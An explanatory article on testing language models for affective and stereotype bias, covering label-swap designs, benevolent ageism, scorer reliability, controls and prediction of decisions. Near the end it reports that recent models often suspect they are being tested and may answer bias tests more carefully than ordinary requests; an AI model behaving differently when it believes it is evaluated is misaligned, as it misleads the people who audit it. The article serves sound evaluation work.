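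The valence shift cannot show whether White men received a kinder account or a less accurate one. The human check suggests that a summary may be more positive because it is less accurate. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full, judged the summaries, and repeatedly commented that the models left out or glossed over painful events. The summaries omitted one person's account of a brother's death and reported a father's murder as a plain fact. Omitting grief can make a summary more positive, but it also leaves out part of the person's experience.

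Subtracting the letter's valence from the summary's can also make a model seem to respond to a group when it doesn't. Suppose the charity's model writes summaries with a valence of 0.60 whatever the letter contains. Disabled tenants' letters average 0.45 and other letters 0.55. The summaries have no gap between the groups, but valence has risen by 0.15 for disabled tenants and by only 0.05 for the others. The model isn't responding to disability, yet it has removed more of the complaint from the most negative letters. This flattening matters too, but it needs a different remedy from a response to the group. The charity can tell the two apart by comparing letters that start with a similar valence, or by including the letter's score in a regression that predicts the summary's score.

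### Separating the group from the rest of the prompt

A prompt about a real person contains much more than a group identifier. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) examined how language models explain automated decisions to the people affected. They trained programs to predict outcomes such as exam failure or bad credit without using attributes such as sex and race. When a prediction was unfavourable, they gave a language model the person's profile and the three factors that most influenced the prediction, and had it write an explanation of the decision.

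The researchers scored the tone with a word list:

**sentiment = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)**

The researchers generated each explanation with three versions of the prompt: one disclosed the person's attributes, one withheld them, and one changed a single attribute. These versions allow five comparisons. The table shows what each comparison isolates and GPT-4.1's results for the profiles of 40 boys and 60 girls whom the program had predicted would fail at school.

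| Comparison | What differs | Result for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls, sex disclosed | The label and the rest of the profile | 0.37 and 0.44, significant |
| Boys and girls, sex withheld | The rest of the profile | No significant difference |
| The same students, sex disclosed and withheld | Whether the label appears | No significant difference |
| Girls under their own label and relabelled as boys | The label alone | 0.44 and 0.36, significant |
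| Girls relabelled as boys, and actual boys | The rest of the profile, under one label | No significant difference |

The word "boy" seems to have made the explanations gloomier. The gap disappeared when the prompt withheld the students' sex, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their scores to about the level of actual boys. If the gap had come from boys having worse grades or more absences, it should have remained when their sex was withheld.

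The relabelling is stronger evidence than the disappearing gap because it compares two explanations for the same girl, whereas a comparison of 40 boys with 60 girls could miss a modest difference. However, the opposite swap, from boy to girl, is not among the study's significant results, so the label has a clear effect only when girls are relabelled as boys. The effect is also small. In an explanation with 25 positive or negative words, a drop of 0.08 amounts to one positive word becoming negative.

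In another case, the gender label did not cause the difference. Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, explained why applicants were refused credit. When women's profiles were labelled "male", the explanations still had an average valence of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men. More women than men had a negative account balance (48% against 30%), which the model tended to describe harshly. But Van den Bulck and colleagues could not explain most of the gap, even after allowing for each applicant's predicted risk. The next step would be to change the details one at a time, such as by giving a man's profile a negative balance. A detail may affect the tone through its own meaning or because the model associates it with women.

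Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that differences caused by the profile can be legitimate, while differences caused by the label alone generally are not. That is a sensible starting point, but the label can also lead the model to bring up a subject. When the researchers changed students' health from good to bad in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's average sentiment fell from 0.44 to 0.38, mostly because of explanations that mentioned health. In nearly half of its mentions of health, the model wrote that health had affected the outcome, although the researchers had stated in the prompt that the program did not use it. Illness is a sad subject, but the model had no good reason to bring it up here.

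The charity can use the same design by adding a sentence about a disability to some letters and removing it from others. This works for a letter about a broken boiler, but not for a request for a wheelchair ramp, where the disability is the reason for writing. For requests like that, the charity has to compare the summary with the original letter.

### Warm text can still stereotype

A gap of zero, or one that favours the target group, can also mislead. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt asked for 500 words on one of 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking or career growth, "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person. They used another model to code who solved the central problem and who helped, and read a selection of the stories closely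 themselves.

The sentence in the paper's title praises Margaret, and a sentiment tool would probably rate it positive because of words like "eager". But "despite her age" implies that older people are not usually eager to change. Another story praised a character who had learned to speak confidently "without apologizing for her age". The researchers connect such praise with benevolent ageism, which treats older people warmly while assuming they are less capable.

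The plots followed a similar pattern. In stories about older adults, a younger character gave substantial help about 55% of the time, while a character the protagonist's age did so 8% of the time. Sometimes the helper took control, as when a daughter decided to renovate her father's home for his safety. Older protagonists solved the central problem in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The stories therefore don't establish that the models portray older people as unable to solve problems.

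The word "for" in the prompt is ambiguous, since "a story about online banking for an older adult" can mean a story that an older adult will read. That meaning might lead a model to write more reassuringly, regardless of what it associates with old age. Repeating the test with "a story in which the main character is an older adult" would remove the ambiguity.

Testers can easily check a compliment for hidden assumptions by swapping the group it describes. "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change" sounds odd if Margaret is 30, which shows that the sentence depends on a belief about older people. They can also record who makes the decisions, who gives help, and whether the text treats an achievement as surprising. Sojib and colleagues recommend involving older adults in such evaluations.

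A friendly tone can also have a practical drawback. In the explanations of law school rejections that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that attributes such as race had played no part. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with an assurance mentioned fewer details of the applicant's record outside the three main factors. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of these details when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it didn't. Claude showed no significant sentiment difference on any of the study's datasets, so a test of tone would have missed this loss of information.

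Models also refuse favourable stereotypes less often than unfavourable ones. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts that linked groups with either positive or negative descriptions. For race, models refused 13.6% of the negative prompts but only 3.4% of the positive ones. They refused to link "Chamar", the name of a caste long treated as untouchable, with "polluted" 8.7% of the time, but refused to link the priestly Brahmin caste with "pure" only 1.0% of the time. A test for insults alone would miss the second association, although both belong to the same hierarchy. Testers should therefore check which groups models compliment, and for what.

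### When every answer is positive

Some models write positively about nearly everything, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. The explanations above had positive average sentiment in all five models, although each told someone about an unfavourable decision. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with alignment training were more benevolent than a human baseline under all three prompt framings. Changing the language altered the size of this tendency but not its direction. Even when told to play a malicious person, the models could not fully imitate people at the less benevolent end of the human range.

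If 98% of the stories are positive for both Ethan and Kwame, the model may treat them alike, or the task may be too easy to reveal a difference. The high ratings in *Edu-MMBias* have the same two possible explanations.

A better test includes some negative content. The tester can give the model the same facts about an employee, such as three late arrivals, one missed deadline and a record sale, and ask for a performance review, naming the employee Ethan in one prompt and Kwame in another. Raters then count how many of the bad facts appear and judge how strongly the review states them. If the model calls Ethan's lateness "flexible timekeeping" but calls Kwame's "lateness", the ratings will differ even if both reviews end warmly. For summaries, the painful events that the psychology researchers looked for in the life stories serve the same purpose.

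### When the gap favours the disadvantaged group

Some tests find that models clearly favour the target group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models acting as recruiters. When job advertisements were worded inclusively, most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. The paper calls this "prosocial overcorrection". When the wording subtly signalled exclusion, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones.

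People disagree about whether to call the first result a bias. One argument for doing so is that the score changes with race even when merit stays the same. According to the paper, such a preference could also create legal problems under US guidance on employment discrimination, whichever group it favours. In addition, nobody chose the size of the preference, and it can appear or disappear with the wording of an advertisement. It is therefore no substitute for a deliberate policy to counteract disadvantage, where an employer decides whom to help and by how much, and can defend that decision.

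The argument against calling the difference a bias is that a CV can reflect past discrimination as well as merit. If a candidate missed out on a good internship because of discrimination, treating the CVs identically preserves that disadvantage, and a higher score may partly correct it. People who hold this view may consider the word "bias" misleading because it implies that the correction is a fault.

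It is most practical for testers to keep measurement separate from judgement. A test report should state the direction and size of any affective bias, which can favour either group. Whether the difference is unfair depends on how the model is used. The argument that favouring a group corrects for disadvantage has some force when a model allocates interviews, but much less when it writes a sentence about someone named Kwame at a bus stop, because better weather in the sentence doesn't benefit him. A warmer tone can also do harm, for example if it softens a disabled tenant's complaint.

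### Whether reasoning removes an association

The size of a gap also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones compared answers with and without reasoning on Bai and colleagues' word association test, which is scored from −1 to 1. Their first experiment covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each model and setting.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reduction |
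|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | under 1% |
| All together | 0.488 | 0.299 | 39% |

The overall reduction of 39% describes none of the models well, since two scores fell by more than two-thirds and two hardly changed. The Claude result is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI comparison uses two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers asked it to think step by step.

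The second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. The models had to pair the eight words with semantic prosody, such as "cause" and "restore", with pleasant and unpleasant words. Reasoning made no significant difference overall (p = 0.31) or in any single model, and the OpenAI and Claude models scored slightly higher with reasoning. The reduction therefore did not extend to word valence without social content, although eight words are a small sample.

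Apsel and Jones suggest that when models reason, they apply values they learned in training. Developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes, but have no reason to train them to treat "cause" as pleasant. The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Associations between race and guilt, which are widely recognised as harmful, fell the most, while associations with skin tone and body weight barely changed. The researchers point out that words such as "dark" and "fat" also have ordinary meanings with good or bad connotations, so a model may not treat them as stereotypes.

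Turning on reasoning can't have erased the association from Claude, because the setting doesn't change the model's parameters and the higher score returns when reasoning is off. It is unclear how reasoning keeps the association out of the answer. Claude may consider fairness from the start, or it may first reach a stereotyped answer and then correct it, and the scores would be the same either way. Apsel and Jones propose examining the reasoning text, which might show where the answers diverge. But this text can be incomplete, so the absence of any mention of race is weak evidence that race had no effect.

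A suppressed association may be harmless to someone who only sees the final answers. But the suppression depends on the model recognising a stereotype, which is harder when the request is for one sentence about Kwame and a chair. Apsel and Jones did not run an affective task, so their result doesn't show that reasoning would remove a difference in tone. The charity should test its summaries with the reasoning setting it will use, and test again if it switches reasoning off to save money.

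## Checking that a test is reliable and valid

A clear gap with a sensible explanation can still come from a poor test. A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Its construct validity is how well it measures what its designers say it measures. Testers should check reliability first, because it takes less work and because a result that changes with every run can't measure anything stable. But a reliable test may still not be valid. For example, a model might label every sentence about illness "tragedy" each time the test is run, but those labels wouldn't show how favourably it presents people who are ill.

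### Repeating the test

The seven-point gap in the constructed comparison of Ethan and Kwame has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the tester repeats the test with new objects, the second gap will differ from the first by chance alone. The two results conflict only if they differ by more than this limit:

**limit = 1.96 × √(first standard error² + second standard error²)**

With a standard error of 2.9 points both times, the limit is about 8 points. A second gap of 1 point would be compatible with the first, but a second gap of −3 points would mean the test had failed.

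Bai and colleagues ran a small evaluation in the winter of 2023–24 and repeated it within a larger one that spring. Runs months apart can be hard to compare, because a company may update a model without changing its name. To check for this, the tester can include an open-weight model with fixed parameters in both runs. If the open-weight model's gap stays the same while the commercial model's gap moves, the shift probably comes from a change in the commercial model rather than a flaw in the test.

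A later or larger version of a model needs its own test. In *Edu-MMBias*, bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA models, but in the Qwen3-VL models it was highest at 8 billion parameters and lower at both 4 and 32 billion. A change between versions doesn't mean the test is faulty, but it does mean that results from tested versions can't support claims about untested ones.

### Rewording the prompt and swapping the answers

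Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much a test's wording affects its results. They trained a RoBERTa model to score sentiment and gave it sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus that differed only in the person's gender. Then they reworded the corpus's templates without changing the content. For example, "The situation makes Ethan feel angry" became "Ethan is feeling angry due to the situation". The table shows how many templates produced more positive scores for each gender.

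| Templates | Men | No significant difference | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 originals | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 reworded versions | 28 | 11 | 1 |

In this task, the verdict changed in 13 of the 40 reworded versions, so a tester using a single template could easily have reached a different conclusion. But only one version reversed which gender was favoured. Most of the others just lost statistical significance, which can happen after a small change in the gap between genders.

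Another task in the study was far less stable. In sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. An average of such figures would not be meaningful. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tested more models and more ways of constructing the sentences, and its findings were consistent with these. These models are much smaller than current chat models, so the swings may differ in size, but there is still reason to check for them in current models.

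A tester can write ten paraphrases and calculate the gap for each. If there were no real difference, nine or more of the ten gaps would point the same way only about 2% of the time. A test with a six-to-four split fails this check. Testers can't run the check on MIST using the totals that Li and colleagues published.

The tester should also reverse the order of the answer options. A model that tends to pick the first option will do so for both groups, which usually hides a gap between them rather than creating one. If position alone decides 60% of the answers, the test can show only 40% of the gap that would otherwise appear.

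### Changing the settings and the scorer

Tests that score free text involve further choices. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, varied these choices and compared the groups with a ratio:

**ratio = mean score of texts about women ÷ mean score of texts about men**

Researchers gave GPT-2 the prompts from BOLD and measured the toxicity of the texts it produced. When the model added 10 tokens (words or parts of words) to each prompt, the ratio of toxicity in texts about women to toxicity in texts about men was 1.07. With 50 tokens, it was 1.43. With 10 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made the texts about men more toxic than those about women. The ratio for sentiment hardly changed with length.

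GPT-3 was also tested with two lengths and two temperatures. The table gives the range of ratios across those four settings for three scoring tools and two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Sentiment (VADER) | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.19 to 1.27 | 1.60 to 1.83 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Short templates, such as "The woman is the most" | 0.98 to 1.07 | 1.22 to 1.88 | 1.29 to 1.41 |

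On the BOLD prompts, one toxicity tool rated texts about women much more toxic than texts about men, and the other rated them less toxic. On the short templates, the two tools agreed. VADER, a sentiment tool, rated texts about women more positive on BOLD and showed almost no difference on the templates. For GPT-3, the choice of tool and prompts therefore affected the measured bias more than length or temperature did. A second sentiment tool gave different results from VADER, but according to a footnote it is a model trained to answer questions, so its scores may not measure sentiment at all.

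The ratio of two averages is unstable when the lower one is close to zero, because a tiny change in it produces a huge change in the ratio. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times as toxic at 40. Reporting the difference between the averages as well avoids this problem.

Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a table with a row for each set of prompts and settings, a column for each tool, and a column of human ratings for some of the texts. The human ratings column is empty in their own example. A tester who already knows how people will use the model can start with the settings those people will use. The test fails if the direction of the gap between groups depends on a setting that users might reasonably change.

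### Using other identifiers for the same group

Agreement across paraphrases doesn't show that the result would hold with other names, because every paraphrase uses the same ones. The tester should repeat the test with new names, group nouns and, if the model accepts them, pictures. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race often gave opposite results.

*Edu-MMBias* tested GPT-4o with written descriptions of students and with portraits. It measured bias as an index's distance from 0.5, the neutral value. For race, the distance in the association task was 0.012 with descriptions and 0.215 with portraits. In a task where the model chose between two students, the distance rose from 0.009 to 0.187. The researchers call images a "backdoor" past safety training. But a portrait also shows clothes, a face and an expression, so the two versions don't contain the same information.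 The comparison also leaves out the affective task.

If the direction of the measured bias differs between names and pictures, the tester should report the two results separately and make no claim about the group in general.

### Controls with a known answer

A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference, such as Ethan against Liam, two names from the same list. The tester can build a stricter control from existing results. Five American and five African names can be divided into two sets of five in 126 ways, only one of which separates the American names from the African ones. The tester calculates the gap between the two sets for each division. If the test has found a difference between the groups, the correct division should produce one of the six largest gaps, regardless of direction. If random mixtures of names often produce gaps just as large, the result probably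 depends on a few unusual names.

A positive control is a comparison that should show a difference. The tester can replace the names with "a wedding" and "a funeral", or show a picture of a puppy or a car crash before the abstract texture. If the model labels its sentences the same way in both cases, a gap of zero between two social groups isn't evidence that the model treats them equally. Li and colleagues published no such control for MIST, so its six near-zero gaps could reflect equal treatment or a test that can't detect a difference.

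Weddings and funerals are an easy case, because bias towards a group is likely to be subtler. The word association test passed a harder control when Apsel and Jones ran it with words that have semantic prosody. Each model first rated the words openly. No model rated words like "restore" significantly differently from words like "cause", although Claude Opus 4.1 came close (p = 0.069). The association test still found the expected difference across the four models. With only four words in each set, the open ratings could have missed a moderate difference.

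The most informative control is a model with a bias of known size. The tester can train a small open model on stories about two invented groups and make some of the stories about one group gloomy. Training versions in which 10%, 30% and 100% of that group's stories are gloomy shows whether the measured gap grows with the bias. An easier substitute is to give an existing model a hidden instruction to show the bias.

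This also shows how small a bias the test can detect. Suppose a model labels 60% of its sentences comedy, and an instruction makes it write a tragedy in one of every ten conversations about Kwame. The comedy rate for Kwame falls to 54%. The test with 300 pairs of prompts would detect this six-point gap only a little more than half the time, so a single null result would be weak evidence of fairness.

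### Comparing the score with other measures

Once the test gives stable results and passes its controls, the tester can compare its results with other measures. Its emotion scores should match ratings from people who read the same texts without knowing which social group each one concerns. If they don't, the scorer or the task has failed.

Disagreement between an indirect test and direct questions is harder to interpret, because indirect tests are meant to find what direct questions miss. If researchers treat agreement as proof that the test works and disagreement as proof that it has found hidden bias, no result can count against the test. They should therefore state in advance which measures ought to agree with the test, and how closely.

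The Straattaal study is useful here because people and models did similar tasks. Oldenhof and colleagues had 83 people take a timed association test and rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on scales from 0 to 100. Seven models took a word association test and rated both varieties on the same scales. One scale ran from "negative" to "positive", so it measured valence directly. Another measured how strongly each variety suggested a migration background.

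The table gives the differences between the ratings of Straattaal and Standard Dutch. Higher numbers mean a stronger link with migration or a more negative rating of Straattaal. The human word association score comes from a separate group of forty people.

| | Word association score | Link with migration, in points | More negative, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
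| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

The word association test paired Straattaal words with names that suggest a migration background, so its results should correlate with the migration ratings. They do, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 across the seven models, but their correlation with the negative ratings is about −0.04. Claude has the strongest association but one of the smallest differences in valence. Seven models is a small sample, but the figures suggest that testing whom a model associates with a variety can't replace testing how positively the model rates it.

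The valence figures also depend on the role the prompt gave the model. Some prompts told it to answer as a Straattaal speaker, some as a non-speaker, and some gave it no role. As speakers, the models rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch. The published differences between roles imply that models without a role rated Straattaal about 25 points lower on average, closer to the human figure of 44 than most of the table suggests.

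The correlation between indirect and direct measures was 0.19 across 83 people and 0.58 across combinations of seven models and three roles. Telling a model to answer as a speaker lowered both its association score and its migration ratings, which by itself raises the correlation for models. The gap between the two correlations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of a difference between people and models.

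The study also shows why a tester should compare the gap between the two varieties as well as overall ratings. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.37 to 0.94, but the correlation for the gap, which is what matters for bias, ranged from −0.54 to 0.71.

Before the main test, Oldenhof and colleagues asked the models to explain the Straattaal words and kept the 75 that the models most often understood. Later, they left out the words that each model had misunderstood, which lowered the scores by only 0.08. Testers can check unfamiliar names in the same way.

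The study did not include an affective attribution test, but its materials could be used for one. A model could read a Straattaal word or its Standard Dutch equivalent, describe a chair, and then label the description. If the test measures valence, Gemma 3 27B should show one of the largest gaps between the two varieties and Qwen3 30B one of the smallest.

### Predicting decisions

A test is more useful if its scores predict how a model treats people. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word association test and then make a related decision in the same prompt. They used a logistic regression, which relates a score to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were 2.68 times as high. The paper calls this an increase in "chance", but the probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. A model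 that decides against the group 50% of the time at a score of 0 would do so 73% of the time at a score of 1.

Two features of the design probably strengthened the link. GPT-4's word pairings were still in its context when it made the decisions, so it may have stayed consistent with them. The decisions also closely resembled the word test. In one, GPT-4 had to suggest which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that matching the tasks so closely may make the decisions less realistic.

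The association test could also miss unequal treatment. It found no bias for Asian or Hispanic names, yet GPT-4 more often recommended applicants with these names for lower-status jobs.

*Edu-MMBias* compared association and affective tests with models' decisions. The models received portraits of two equally qualified students and recommended one, for instance to represent a university at an innovation summit. The association index correlated with the decision index at about 0.73 on average, and the affective index at about 0.00. The researchers conclude that the models' affective responses have no connection with their decisions.

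That conclusion would make affective tests a poor way to look for discrimination if it held in general, but the two figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each point in the analysis is one model's result for one attribute, such as GPT-5.2 on health, and both figures are averages over several graphs. The text doesn't give the number of points. With ten points, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.63 to 0.63. An average of zero could also come from one graph with a correlation of 0.6 and another with −0.6. That is plausible here because the models tended to favour low-income students in both tasks, but their affective ratings favoured poor health while their decisions favoured good health.

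An unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists describe the limit with this formula, in which a reliability of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)**

Suppose affective bias and decisions truly correlate at 0.7. If the decision index has a reliability of 0.8 and the affective index only 0.1, the observed correlation will be about 0.2. The uniformly positive ratings in *Edu-MMBias* may have made the affective index this unreliable. Repeating the affective task with new textures would show how reliable the index is.

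It is also unclear what the association task measured. The main text and the prompt describe a choice between "education-related" and "non-education-related", but the appendix describes 25 positive and 25 negative words. If the task used those words, it also measured valence, and the correlation of 0.73 would be evidence that valence can predict decisions. The failure would then be due to the abstract textures, which have nothing to do with choosing a student.

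The result is a good reason not to use ratings of abstract textures to predict admissions decisions. It is much weaker evidence about tests that score what a model writes about a person, but those tests still need evidence of their own. A sound test would run the affective task and the decision in separate conversations and report a correlation for each attribute.

Sometimes the tone is the outcome a test needs to measure. The housing charity cares whether the model's summaries are bleaker than the letters, even if the model makes no decisions. It could give staff two summaries of the same letter that differ in tone and see whether staff assign the repair a different priority.

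### Comparing short tests with realistic tasks

A score can predict decisions that resemble the test and still fail to predict ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined this for stereotypes about gender and occupation in *Bias in Language Models*. In their short tests, they measured, for example, whether a model was more likely to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. For realistic tasks, they had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. They counted the male and female pronouns in these texts and applied the same three bias measures to both kinds of task.

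In the short tests, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. Results on the realistic tasks also agreed little with one another, so a good result on bedtime stories didn't guarantee a good result on language exercises.

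The study tested only seven older models and didn't measure valence. The researchers also wrote the realistic prompts instead of taking them from real users. Even so, the finding is a reason not to choose a model by its score on a task like labelling a sentence about a bottle.

The result from Lum and colleagues doesn't contradict the link that Bai and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues compared answers within one model and matched the decision to the words in the test. Lum and colleagues compared different models, on tasks that resembled the short tests much less. The charity should test candidate models on its own letters. If a short test ranks the models differently, the charity should use the ranking from the letters.

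### Whether the model recognises the test

Researchers who argue for indirect tasks assume that these tasks get past a model's training to avoid offensive answers. Li and colleagues write that their approach avoids triggering "social desirability filters", but they didn't test this.

Refusals give mixed evidence on whether indirect tasks, such as word association, avoid triggering a model's safety training. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused none of the word association prompts but about 20% of the decision prompts. In MIST, however, GPT-4o gave valid answers to only about a quarter of the word association prompts. If many of its invalid answers were refusals, the indirect task did trigger its safety training.

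The Straattaal study gives a reason to doubt that open questions always make models more careful. When Oldenhof and colleagues named the language varieties and the backgrounds in the word association prompt, the models' scores rose by 0.36 on average. Greater care should have lowered them. Perhaps safety training covers racial insults but not beliefs about who uses Dutch slang.

During evaluations, recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. A model that recognises a bias test may answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, so the tester needs to know whether it recognises these tasks as tests.

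Researchers can check whether a model recognises bias tests by showing it a mixture of test prompts and ordinary writing requests, each in a separate conversation, and asking what the sender is trying to learn. If its answers mention bias for 150 of 200 test prompts and 20 of 200 ordinary requests, it can tell them apart. Similar counts would suggest that it can't. The ordinary requests are needed because a model might mention bias in every answer. This method shows only whether the model can identify a test when asked, not whether it does so while doing the task.

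To check whether recognising the test changes the model's answers, the tester can begin half the conversations by stating that the request is part of a bias test. If the gap between groups is smaller in those conversations, the model adjusts its answers when told about the test, and it had not fully adjusted them in the other half. If the gap is the same, either the model had already recognised the test without being told, or recognising it makes no difference. Placing the same comparison inside a realistic task, such as summarising a letter, can help separate these explanations.

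To see whether the model recognised the test, the tester can also search the reasoning it writes before answering for mentions of bias, stereotypes or evaluation, although finding none proves little. A model may recognise a stereotype without realising that it is being tested. Apsel and Jones found lower scores when Claude reasoned, but this may mean only that it noticed the race or gender in the prompt.

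Another risk is that the templates of a well-known test may have been in the model's training data. The tester can check for this by comparing results on the published prompts with results on newly written ones of the same kind. If the gap between social groups is much smaller with the published prompts, the model may have learned how to answer them.

### A checklist for published results

| Question to ask | Warning sign |
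|---|---|
| Does the gap have the same direction in every paraphrase and answer order? | The study gives only a total across templates |
| Does it hold for other names, nouns or pictures? | A claim about a whole group rests on one short list |
| Do different scorers agree with one another and with human readers? | One tool scored everything, and nobody checked its labels |
| How large is the gap between interchangeable names? | It is as large as the gap between groups |
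| Did the test detect a difference that the researchers knew was there? | The study treats a gap of zero as fairness without this control |
| Did the researchers say in advance which other measures should agree? | They count both agreement and disagreement as support |
| Does the score predict decisions made in a separate conversation? | The study gives an average correlation without the number of points |
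| Does the result hold in a task that people really give the model? | The only evidence comes from artificial prompts |
| Could the model tell that it was a bias test? | The prompt mentions fairness, or the study omits refusals |
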